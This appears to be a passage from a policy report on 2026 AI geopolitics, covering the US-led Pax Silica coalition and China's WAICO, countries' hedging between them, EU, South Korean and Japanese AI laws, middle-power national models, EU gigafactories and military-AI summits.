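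There is some evidence of new purchasing decisions, though not for AI models like Claude. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites the French domestic intelligence agency's decision to replace Palantir, an American data-analysis company, with the French firm ChapsVision, and a similar change in Germany. The French agency announced its decision in June, so it had probably begun planning the change before the order.

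Much of the policy that politicians linked to the shutdown also predated it. In the days before 12 June, the Commission proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package and Canada published its national AI strategy. Britain already had a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies. The order strengthened the case for these programmes.

The Commission's July action plan on cybersecurity and AI came afterwards and deals more directly with access. It aims to set up structured ways for Europeans to use advanced models safely. The Commission and ENISA are also working on a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. Neither the plan nor the platform would require an American company to supply a model, or stop Washington from forbidding the company to do so.

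American customers also lost access to Fable 5, which probably helped end the shutdown quickly. If AI companies learn to verify their users' nationality, Washington could cut off only foreigners. Such an order might last longer, because fewer people in the United States would press for allies' access to be restored.

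## Pax Silica and China's rival organisation

Officials from dozens of countries met in Washington on 25 June 2026 to join or endorse Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI and semiconductor supply chains. Three weeks later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China leads. Kazakhstan joined both. By August, US officials were drafting a letter to tell partners that they had to choose between the two.

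### How Pax Silica grew

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Seven countries signed its founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel (Kertai, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, 2026). Other counts are higher. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, includes the Netherlands and the UAE among the founders, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) gives eleven signatories. The count of seven fits later events better, because the Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign until June 2026.

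Qatar and the UAE had joined by the end of January, and India signed in February. Sweden, Finland and the Philippines followed in the spring. The largest group came with the June summit. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) lists Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama and the EU itself. The later members widened the coalition beyond rich technology exporters. Chile and Argentina mine copper and lithium, and Panama has the canal.

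By August the declaration had 25 signatories, according to Kertai. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an analysis for the think tank ORF America, likewise lists 24 countries and the EU, plus Taiwan, which takes part but has not signed. Canada attended the launch but has not joined, and critics have called it inconsistent to leave out Canada and Mexico.

European governments disagreed about joining. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to the EU's technological sovereignty. France was among the strongest sceptics and, according to Tao, described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

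### Three texts with different signatories

News reports often treat Pax Silica as a single agreement, but governments have signed three separate texts under its name.

| | Founding declaration | AI Opportunity Statement | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2025 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| Signatories | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | 35 countries | 10 countries |
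| Main subject | Cooperation on supply chains, from minerals to AI models | Light regulation, investment and wider use of AI | Protection of technology and infrastructure |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |

The founding declaration, which neglobal.eu's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces in full, covers minerals, energy, chips, data centres, networks and AI models. Its signatories intend to coordinate how they protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". In return, they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to all the technologies that AI depends on. The text does not name China. It also does not bar signatories from joining another AI organisation, which became important in August.

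The AI Opportunity Statement is mainly about domestic policy. Its signatories favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). They also agreed to cooperate on research into energy and minerals, make cross-border venture capital easier and explore exporting AI systems together, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). New India Abroad reported that Helberg had earlier said the United States would resist "the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations", an aim in tension with the EU's AI Act.

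The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November goes furthest on security. It names two categories of assets that signatories should protect together, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile government a military advantage or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, power grids, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

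Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE, Britain and the United States signed the declaration on AI supply chain security. All ten had joined Pax Silica by February. They signed at what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat", so later members such as Kazakhstan may be absent only because they weren't invited. The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). It is unclear whether they did. Some EU members worried that the American proposals were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology policy.

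### What members have to do

None of the three texts creates a legal duty. According to Tao, the European Commission has described the founding declaration as a non-binding political statement. The San Francisco Declaration calls for stronger enforcement of each country's existing policies, but as Phoenix points out, it contains no common list of controlled goods or shared rules on exports to China.

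A government that ignored all three texts would therefore break no law. Its companies would still have to obey American export controls, which apply whether or not their country has joined. Pax Silica could make those controls easier to enforce if members shared customs data or adopted matching rules, but each would have to do so through its own laws.

The coalition's loose form let Helberg add 18 signatories in eight months, because no parliament had to ratify anything, and it let each country contribute what it was good at. Bean calls the arrangement a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which the United States makes separate agreements with each partner. But members have promised much less to one another than to Washington, and even those promises are vague. When China withheld rare earths from Japan in 2026, for example, no other member was obliged to share its stocks.

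### Projects and money

Pax Silica has announced several projects, but there is little public evidence of spending.

| Project | Money | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million that the State Department intends to provide, plus outside investors | No public record of money approved by Congress or spent |
| Panama cargo project | Up to $50 million | Applications closed on 20 August; no confirmed winner by 17 November |
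| Philippine industrial zone | No confirmed total | Planned; large protests |
| Foundry School, with Stanford University | No published budget | Announced in June |
| Five working groups | No separate budget | Proposed in November |

The State Department announced the fund in March to support minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had approved or officials had spent. Bean names Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala as possible co-investors. Their money could matter more than the American contribution of $250 million, which would cover only a small part of the cost of one advanced chip factory.

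The Panama project has a clearer purpose. Its platform would combine cargo lists, customs declarations and shipping records, then use AI to estimate which shipments are suspicious. Low-risk cargo from trusted companies would clear customs faster, and inspectors could concentrate on the rest. American officials promote the service as Pax Pass and hope to extend it from Panama to a "Silicon Highway" of ports in other countries.

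Such a system could catch a container of AI servers if its paperwork described ordinary computers. It would have trouble detecting the kind of fraud that Singaporean prosecutors allege, in which buyers lied to manufacturers about who would use the servers, because every later document could repeat the lie and still match. Panama is also far from the Southeast Asian routes that investigators suspect smugglers of using, though it is well placed for tracking South American minerals.

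Applicants had an unusually short time, from 12 to 20 August, to propose a platform that would handle several countries' customs data. The official listing allows up to three awards of up to $50 million each, but gives the programme's estimated total funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times notes that this does not prove the money is missing. Bean's figure of $50 billion for the project is probably a mistake for $50 million.

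The five working groups would cover innovation policy, the use of AI in major industries, supply chains, secure ports and industrial hubs, and technology security. They could eventually produce the common rules that the declarations lack. A US Senate committee has asked the State Department for a strategy on Pax Silica, but its request is not law.

Bean, who supports Pax Silica, wrote that it had produced few tangible results and needed firm investments, mineral purchase agreements or new construction by its first anniversary on 12 December 2026. It has added members much faster than projects, so it is hard to say what a country would lose by leaving.

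### The planned zone in the Philippines

The largest physical project is a 4,000-acre (about 16 square kilometres) industrial zone in the Philippines. It would host robotics, rare-earth processing and other manufacturing in which China now leads. Helberg presents it as a model for other countries, with private companies building and running the plants. In May he said the State Department would hold the site as diplomatic property.

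The Philippines could gain a great deal. Electronics already make up more than half of its exports, but most of the work is assembly and testing. It also mines large amounts of nickel and sends most of the ore to China. Processing more minerals at home would keep more of their value in the country, and American companies might invest more readily in a site with State Department backing.

But *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against the zone. In August, protesters had also gathered outside the American embassy in Manila. American control of land is sensitive in the Philippines, where the constitution bars foreigners from owning land and the Senate voted in 1991 against keeping American military bases. A foreign-run enclave could become an issue in every election, which would worry the investors it is meant to attract.

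The Philippines also risks Chinese retaliation. China is a major buyer of Philippine goods, and the two countries' ships regularly confront each other in the South China Sea. The Philippines depends on American military help in that dispute, so it is less able than Indonesia or Kazakhstan to hedge between the United States and China.

### WAICO and China's offer

China proposed WAICO in 2025, but no country formally announced its membership until representatives signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO therefore has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica, which has no treaty.

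Its purposes are broad: members are to promote international cooperation, follow the principles of the UN Charter and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua does not describe any governing council, voting system, membership fee or means of settling disputes. Without those details, it is unclear how much control China would have or whether members could reject its proposals.

WAICO's founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos are among the Asian members. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony and told the conference that every nation needed "a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence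 gave WAICO some legitimacy, but the organisation is not a UN agency.

China offers members a voice in setting AI standards, such as how developers should test a model before selling it. This could appeal to governments that have had little influence over the companies whose products they use. It could also help Chinese companies, because a country that adopts standards based on Chinese products will find those products easier to approve and buy.

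Xi Jinping has also promoted Chinese open-weight models as an alternative to American technology, according to China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026). Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers. They looked more attractive after Washington's June order to Anthropic, because no foreign government could switch off a model already running in a Kazakh or Indonesian data centre.

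But a country can use these models without joining WAICO, and developers in the United States and Europe can download them too. Xinhua's accounts include no promise that Chinese companies will keep releasing their best models. Running a large model for millions of people also takes many AI chips, which China cannot yet export in quantity. A country could easily want both American chips and Chinese models, and there is no technical barrier to using them together.

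Beijing opposes Pax Silica, arguing that AI belongs to all humanity and that no "small circle" of countries should control it. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive American companies of customers. The argument about costs is sound, since duplicating Chinese mines and refineries will be expensive, but China's treatment of Japan gives other countries a good reason to pay for alternatives. Helberg made this argument when India joined, describing the coalition as a refusal of "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026).

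### The draft letter of August 2026

On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft warned that they could not belong to both the American coalition and China's competing framework, although it did not name China. It said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and called signing the Pax Silica declaration a "commitment", not merely "a membership subscription" (Stanciuc 2026, *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*).

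The draft would have gone beyond anything its recipients had signed. Even the founding declaration has no rule about membership of other groups, and some of the 35 countries had endorsed only the AI Opportunity Statement, which the State Department describes as a symbolic agreement on a "common purpose" and "shared vision" with the United States.

There is no public confirmation that the department sent the letter. Reuters could not determine when the department would send it or whether officials might change it first. The department would not comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents".

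In October the department openly made a similar demand. It told the Associated Press that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote a competing vision for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI (ABC News, *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*, 2026).

The word "substantively" may be deliberate. It could let a country stay in WAICO if it did little more than attend meetings. But Washington could also decide that signing the founding agreement was substantive enough. The department has not published a test or a deadline, so partners have to guess how much contact with WAICO it will accept.

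### Kazakhstan's membership of both

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June as its first Central Asian member. Three weeks later its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, was in Shanghai for the founding of WAICO. In August, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both, and Reuters reported that this had caused alarm in Washington.

Kazakhstan has minerals that chipmakers need and cheap electricity for data centres. In 2025 an American company agreed to develop two large Kazakh deposits of tungsten, a metal whose exports China restricts. Earlier in 2026 the Kazakh government signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data center valley". Kazakhstan also hopes that Pax Silica will bring manufacturing jobs and partnerships with technology companies.

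Kazakhstan gets investment, trade and a voice in WAICO from China. Kazakh officials put Chinese direct investment at a record $2.8 billion in 2025, and Xi met President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in July to expand cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. That one-year total is not comparable with the American figure of $10 billion, which is the most that a project still to be built might cost.

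It is also hard to credit either organisation with these benefits, because the tungsten deal predates Pax Silica and Chinese companies were investing in Kazakhstan long before WAICO. Membership may have helped Kazakhstan keep the goodwill of both governments, but neither organisation has itself provided much yet.

Expulsion from Pax Silica alone would therefore do Kazakhstan little harm. The bigger danger is that Washington would also delay the chips. Since October 2023, American rules have required a licence to export advanced processors to Kazakhstan, so the Commerce Department could slow the Nvidia project without mentioning WAICO. Huawei could not easily supply enough chips to replace Nvidia's.

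Leaving WAICO would carry risks too. Kazakhstan is landlocked between China and Russia, both WAICO founders, and most of its oil exports cross Russian territory. Beijing could disrupt trade within days by slowing customs checks at the border, without announcing sanctions. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that the country was in a "very precarious spot" and did not want a "binary choice".

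Washington would also lose from expelling Kazakhstan, because it would push away a supplier of the minerals that Pax Silica exists to secure. Kazakhstan still belonged to both organisations in late October. Its minerals probably give it some protection, but a smaller country without them could not count on the same patience from Washington.

### India and Indonesia

India has moved closer to the American side. It was not a founder of Pax Silica but signed in February 2026, the same month a trade deal with Washington lowered the general American tariff on Indian goods. It also signed the San Francisco Declaration, and the second phase of the Panama project would include it. It was not known to have joined WAICO.

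India had its own reasons to look for other suppliers. In 2025 Chinese licensing delays left Indian carmakers short of rare-earth magnets, and the two countries dispute their border. Staying out of WAICO therefore probably harmed India less than it would have harmed Kazakhstan. India still imports many of its electronic components from China, so it remains exposed to Chinese export restrictions until Pax Silica or another source provides alternatives.

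The benefits of Pax Silica membership are hard to measure for India too. Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced more than $60 billion of investment in India in late 2025, before it joined. They wanted access to India's engineers and its large market, and would probably have invested without Pax Silica.

Indonesia instead became a founding member of WAICO. The country is the world's largest nickel producer and a leading exporter of tin, which electronics makers use in solder. Chinese companies built much of its nickel-processing industry, so joining a Chinese-led organisation was consistent with its existing economic ties.

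Indonesia has not joined Pax Silica, but Bean reports that the second phase of the Panama project would include Indonesia. American officials evidently still want Indonesian ports in the system, regardless of their colleagues' views on WAICO.

The American licence rule of November 2026 also covers advanced chips going to Indonesia. The same rule covers Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, so it may not be a penalty for Indonesia joining WAICO, despite the timing. The rule could still make Indonesian companies more interested in Chinese suppliers.

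### Does exclusivity make a coalition trustworthy?

The American argument is strongest where partners share sensitive information. To protect a supply chain together, governments may have to reveal which factories depend on a single supplier, which ports have weak inspections and how data centres check their customers. A member with close ties to Beijing might pass this information on, or come under pressure to do so. The other members would then have good reason to share less.

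Commitment also matters because the coalition wants companies to spend billions of dollars on mines and factories that will take years to pay for themselves. A supplier that might side with China in a crisis would make those investments risky. A country that gave up its place in a Chinese-led organisation would show that it is willing to make sacrifices for the partnership.

However, that sacrifice is a stronger signal from some countries than from others. India could stay out of WAICO without giving up much, so its absence is weak evidence of how it would behave under Chinese pressure. Kazakhstan's membership reflects its geography at least as much as its loyalty. WAICO's published purposes also do not require members to share secrets or weaken export controls.

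Singapore helped found Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco Declaration and was not known to have joined WAICO. Four days after the signing, the Commerce Department put it on the list of countries with a high risk of chip diversion. Even the coalition's most committed members can have companies that resell servers, and American officials did not treat membership as proof that Singapore was secure.

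The UAE is better evidence for exclusivity, because it gave up its AI ties with China in return for American chips. Officials can also check whether a data centre contains Huawei equipment. A ban on Chinese equipment in shared data centres, or on passing members' information to Beijing, would address the security problem more directly than a ban on joining WAICO.

### Does forcing a choice drive countries away?

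Opponents of the ultimatum think it will push countries towards China, or at least make them resent the United States. Masalimova's remark that "everyone is hedging" suggests that the demand is unwelcome. China can exploit this by telling governments that WAICO asks them to give up nothing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the two approaches differ because Washington already has a strong network of allies and can be selective, while Beijing needs to attract countries from outside that network.

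Little evidence so far suggests that countries are leaving because of the demand. Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration after the State Department's October warning, including India, Qatar and the UAE, which all have important economic ties with China. But these countries had joined Pax Silica early and may never have considered WAICO, so their signatures do not show how a more reluctant partner would respond.

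The claim has also not been tested directly, because Washington has not publicly punished any country for joining WAICO. Countries may be staying because they do not believe the warning. If the United States expelled Kazakhstan from Pax Silica or withheld chips from it, other governments would see what they risked by staying in WAICO. Some would probably leave, while others might decide not to build anything important on American technology.

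The demand is more likely to keep countries outside Pax Silica from joining than to draw them away from WAICO. Brazil and Indonesia joined WAICO before the draft letter became public. Under a strict reading of the October statement, they would have to leave WAICO to join Pax Silica, whose main fund has no confirmed money. Chips, investment or guaranteed access to American models might persuade them to switch, but a place in a working group probably would not.

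A strict rule would also conflict with American plans for the Panama project. Customs data from Indonesian ports would be useful to Washington whichever organisations Indonesia belongs to, and the State Department would have to make an exception or leave a large gap in its Silicon Highway.

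## Developing AI under different rules

The AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026 is a non-binding commitment by its signatories to regulate AI lightly. Several middle powers have nonetheless passed their own AI laws, funded their own models and proposed limits on military AI. A country's AI law works only if foreign companies want access to its market. A competitive model requires money and chips, and limits on weapons require the consent of the countries that have those weapons.

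### What the EU, South Korean and Japanese laws require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the strictest of the laws. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, all providers of general-purpose models must document how their models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or a loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), or basic arithmetic steps.

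The Act also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, including hiring, policing and medical devices. It covers any company that sells AI in the EU or whose AI produces results that people use there, as the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI must give users a meaningful explanation of its results, let humans intervene and keep safety records, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Additional safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOPs, ten times the EU threshold. A system can fall into both groups, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. South Korea was the first individual country to impose such safety duties, but the EU's equivalent duties had applied since August 2025. Korean officials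 nevertheless called South Korea's duties a world first, according to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full force since September 2025, mainly tells the government to support AI. It asks companies to cooperate with official policy and lets the government investigate harmful cases and offer guidance, but it imposes no fines. Japan relies on its existing copyright, privacy and criminal laws for the rest.

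| | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for the largest models | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks | Safety measures | None specific to them |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOPs | 10^26 FLOPs | None |
| Highest fine for a model provider | 3% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won (about $20,000) per violation | None |
| Enforcement in December 2026 | In force for model providers since August | Most investigations and fines deferred until at least January 2027 | Guidance only |

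A 3% fine would be $12 billion for a company with $400 billion of revenue, about Alphabet's revenue in 2025. The maximum Korean fine that the news site AlgeriaTech reports would be too small to matter to any large developer. Korean law also allows orders to suspend a service, which would matter more.

The European Commission can also demand access to a model for testing, or have it withdrawn from the market. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it says it intends to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use these powers only if talks fail.

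### Why the EU delayed part of its law

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that they will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The amendment also softened some duties. Companies must now support AI literacy among their staff rather than ensure it, and fewer systems count as safety components. But it also banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

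By then, the American campaign against EU technology rules had been under way for more than a year. In February 2025 US Vice President J.D. Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry, and Meta and Alphabet complained about the AI Act's broad definition of high risk, according to Fortune (2025). CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* reports that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to lobby against the EU's digital rules.

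The most specific American threat concerned two other laws, the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act, which govern competition and content on large online platforms. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that tariffs on European steel and aluminium would fall only if the EU weakened them. ECFR's *Thrown under the omnibus* argues that Brussels had already tried to appease Washington with softer policies and got nothing in return. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, publicly refused to trade the rules away, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc's Tech Rules* (2025).

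Europeans had their own reasons for delay. The technical standards companies needed were late, and member states were slow to set up national authorities, according to the law firm CMS. In September 2024, before Donald Trump's re-election, a report by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi criticised the EU's technology rules as a burden on competitiveness. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

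PYMNTS names both the Draghi report and Trump's tariff threats as pressures on the Commission. The amendment's content fits the domestic explanation better. The Act's rules for general-purpose models affect American developers most, and the Commission began enforcing them on schedule in August 2026. The amendment widened the powers of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises those developers. The delayed rules also burden European manufacturers, banks and hospitals. American threats may have made a delay easier to agree, but Washington did not get the change that would have helped its AI companies most.

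### South Korea's grace period

South Korean companies also asked their government to suspend its AI law. The science ministry refused in September 2025, which left open the possibility of trade tension with the United States, according to Yoo (2025). It refused again that December but promised flexible enforcement and a pause on fines, according to Yoo (2025), *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

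The pause extends beyond fines. The US International Trade Administration and Yoo (2026) report that the ministry is also deferring investigations for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. AlgeriaTech, however, says that only fines are on hold. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". For now, South Korea's law is closer in practice to Japan's than to the EU's.

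South Korea's motive seems mainly domestic. The ministry wanted to help a young AI industry, and it renamed the AI Basic Act's oversight body the "National AI Strategy Committee". American companies had a reason to object, because large foreign providers such as OpenAI and Google must appoint a representative in South Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. In the trade deal of November 2025, Seoul promised not to discriminate against American companies in its digital rules. The deal mentions network fees and online platforms, but not the AI Basic Act. Japan's law gave Washington less to object to because it imposes almost no costs.

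### Models from France, South Korea and Switzerland

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is Europe's best-known AI developer. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML. Mistral trained Mistral Large 3, its largest model at the end of that year, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 processors. In 2026 Washington approved 25 times as many Nvidia chips for Alibaba alone.

South Korea runs a state-backed competition to develop national AI models, with a budget of about 530 billion won ($390 million). In August 2025 the government chose five groups of companies, gave them data and access to Nvidia processors, and planned to drop the weakest over time. In January 2026 the government eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, because its model contained a component from Alibaba's Qwen and so did not count as independent.

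Apertus is an AI model built as a public project by two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released it in September 2025 with its training data and code, whereas Mistral and the Korean companies usually publish only the trained parameters. The team left out of the training data any material from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect it, and designed the model to meet the EU's transparency rules, although Switzerland is not an EU member.

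| | Mistral | South Korean programme | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funding | Private investors, led by ASML | Government and large companies | Public research money |
| Training processors | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Openness | Open-weight | Mostly open-weight | Parameters, data and code |
| A published result | Mistral Large 3: sixth among open-weight models on LMArena at release | LG's K-EXAONE: average of 72 on 13 tests, against 69 for Alibaba's Qwen3 | 67.5% on general tests, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 |

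These results come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the three. LMArena asks people to choose between two anonymous answers, while LG and the Swiss team ran their own comparisons. Those comparisons also did not use the strongest rivals available. Llama 3.1 was more than a year old when Apertus matched it, and Qwen3 had been out for months before K-EXAONE. All these scores are now old by industry standards.

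A more recent indicator is the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models. According to South Korea's science ministry, cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the list includes 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight Korean models from 2025. Four more Korean models made the list in the first half of 2026. The list shows that South Korea is a serious producer, but it does not measure quality. Brookings judges that the Korean models still trail the best American and Chinese ones.

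The amount of computing behind these models also determines which legal duties apply to them. A standard estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which works out to about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is 63% of the EU threshold and 6% of the Korean one. K-EXAONE uses about 23 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on roughly 11 trillion tokens, so its training took about 1.5 × 10^24 operations.

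The strictest duties therefore fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, though Mistral's largest models may also exceed the EU threshold. Washington can argue that the rules discriminate. European and Korean officials can answer that the thresholds apply to every developer, and that a model trained with far more computing power is more likely to be dangerous.

### Which parts still come from the United States or China

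All three projects trained their models on Nvidia chips. The US government could not shut down models running on those chips with an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, but it could delay delivery of the new chips that every new generation of models needs.

South Korea's reliance on Nvidia is growing. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 processors to the Korean government and Korean firms. Korean start-ups also design their own chips, and LG has approved one from FuriosaAI for running its models. But TSMC makes that chip in Taiwan, so the American foreign direct product rule could still apply to it. South Korea has some protection because Nvidia needs Korean memory for its processors.

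Japan has made a similar choice. A new company called Noetra, which has 44 corporate and institutional investors, is developing models for robots and factories. Noetra plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, according to Brookings. The project's main advantage is data from Japanese factory floors, which American and Chinese developers can't easily get.

AI developers in middle powers can also depend on American money and customers. According to Brookings, Mistral has expanded into hosting other companies' models and selling computing capacity, and relies increasingly on Microsoft for finance and business. China's influence comes through software, because its open-weight models are cheap and good enough to tempt developers who would otherwise build their own. Naver Cloud's disqualification shows how easily a Chinese component can end up in a national model. Beijing could not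 have switched off the component, so the Korean rule seems to have been more about building skills at home than about security.

### Europe's gigafactories and one American company

Europe's largest attempt to reduce its shortage of computing power is a plan for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven. The EU and its member states would provide up to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors.

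At the exchange rate Brookings uses, the full €30 billion is about $35 billion. Amazon told investors in February 2026 to expect capital spending of about $200 billion that year:

$35 billion ÷ $200 billion × 365 days ≈ 64 days

Amazon would therefore spend as much as the whole European programme in about nine weeks, and as much as the programme's public share in about three weeks. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, or about $35 billion every 18 days. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, since Amazon also builds warehouses and European companies invest outside the programme. But the European money will take years to spend, and most of it is private investment that nobody has yet promised.

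A European developer with access to even part of one gigafactory could still train a much larger model than any Europe has produced. The Commission has said each site would have about 100,000 advanced processors, more than 30 times the number Mistral used for Large 3. Seven sites would have 700,000 processors and need about 1.4 gigawatts, less than a third of the power planned for the UAE's campus. That would not be enough to run AI services for most of Europe's 450 million people and its businesses, so many of them would remain customers of American cloud companies.

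Brookings thinks Europe's main problem is fragmentation, because governments compete over where the computers will go and whose company will lead. Splitting the money among seven sites could repeat this problem, although it would also make the programme easier for member states to support. Several countries could instead build a frontier model jointly.

### The summits on military AI

The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, so governments have dealt with them separately. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compares the support for each summit's final document.

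| Summit | Document | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No |

The 2026 text (REAIM, 2026) is the most practical of the three, though none of its provisions are binding. It recommends that governments train the people who use military AI, test systems for defined tasks, keep records that investigators can follow and name an official responsible for military AI. People remain legally responsible for decisions, and AI that advises commanders should "support, not replace" their judgement. Governments should also consider crisis hotlines in case an AI system causes an unintended escalation.

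Only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the text on the final day, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later published a list of 45 in *A Coruña Declaration*, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Ukraine and Pakistan. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. Others were uncomfortable with the more concrete commitments.

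The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each country would be safer if all accepted limits but fears being the only one to do so. This applies to a limit on how fast a weapon may choose its targets, because speed can decide a battle. It applies less to most of the A Coruña text, because better testing and training make a weapon more reliable for the army that owns it, so a government has reason to adopt them even if its enemies do not.

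The text leaves out the hardest subject, nuclear weapons. An expert commission set up by REAIM had recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use them. Many middle powers would support this, but in December 2025 Britain and France joined the United States and Russia in voting against a UN resolution on human control of nuclear command systems, which passed by 118 votes to 9, according to the United Nations. The most important promise came from the two great powers, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

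### American and Russian opposition at the UN

The Netherlands and South Korea also took their ideas to the UN General Assembly. Their first resolution on military AI passed in 2024 with American support. Klare (2025) recounts in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that in November 2025 the United States voted against a similar text in committee, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The text still passed by 166 votes to 5. It only called for further discussion, but the U.S. government said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that a third resolution, which proposed a "structured dialogue", won the support of 171 states in October 2026.

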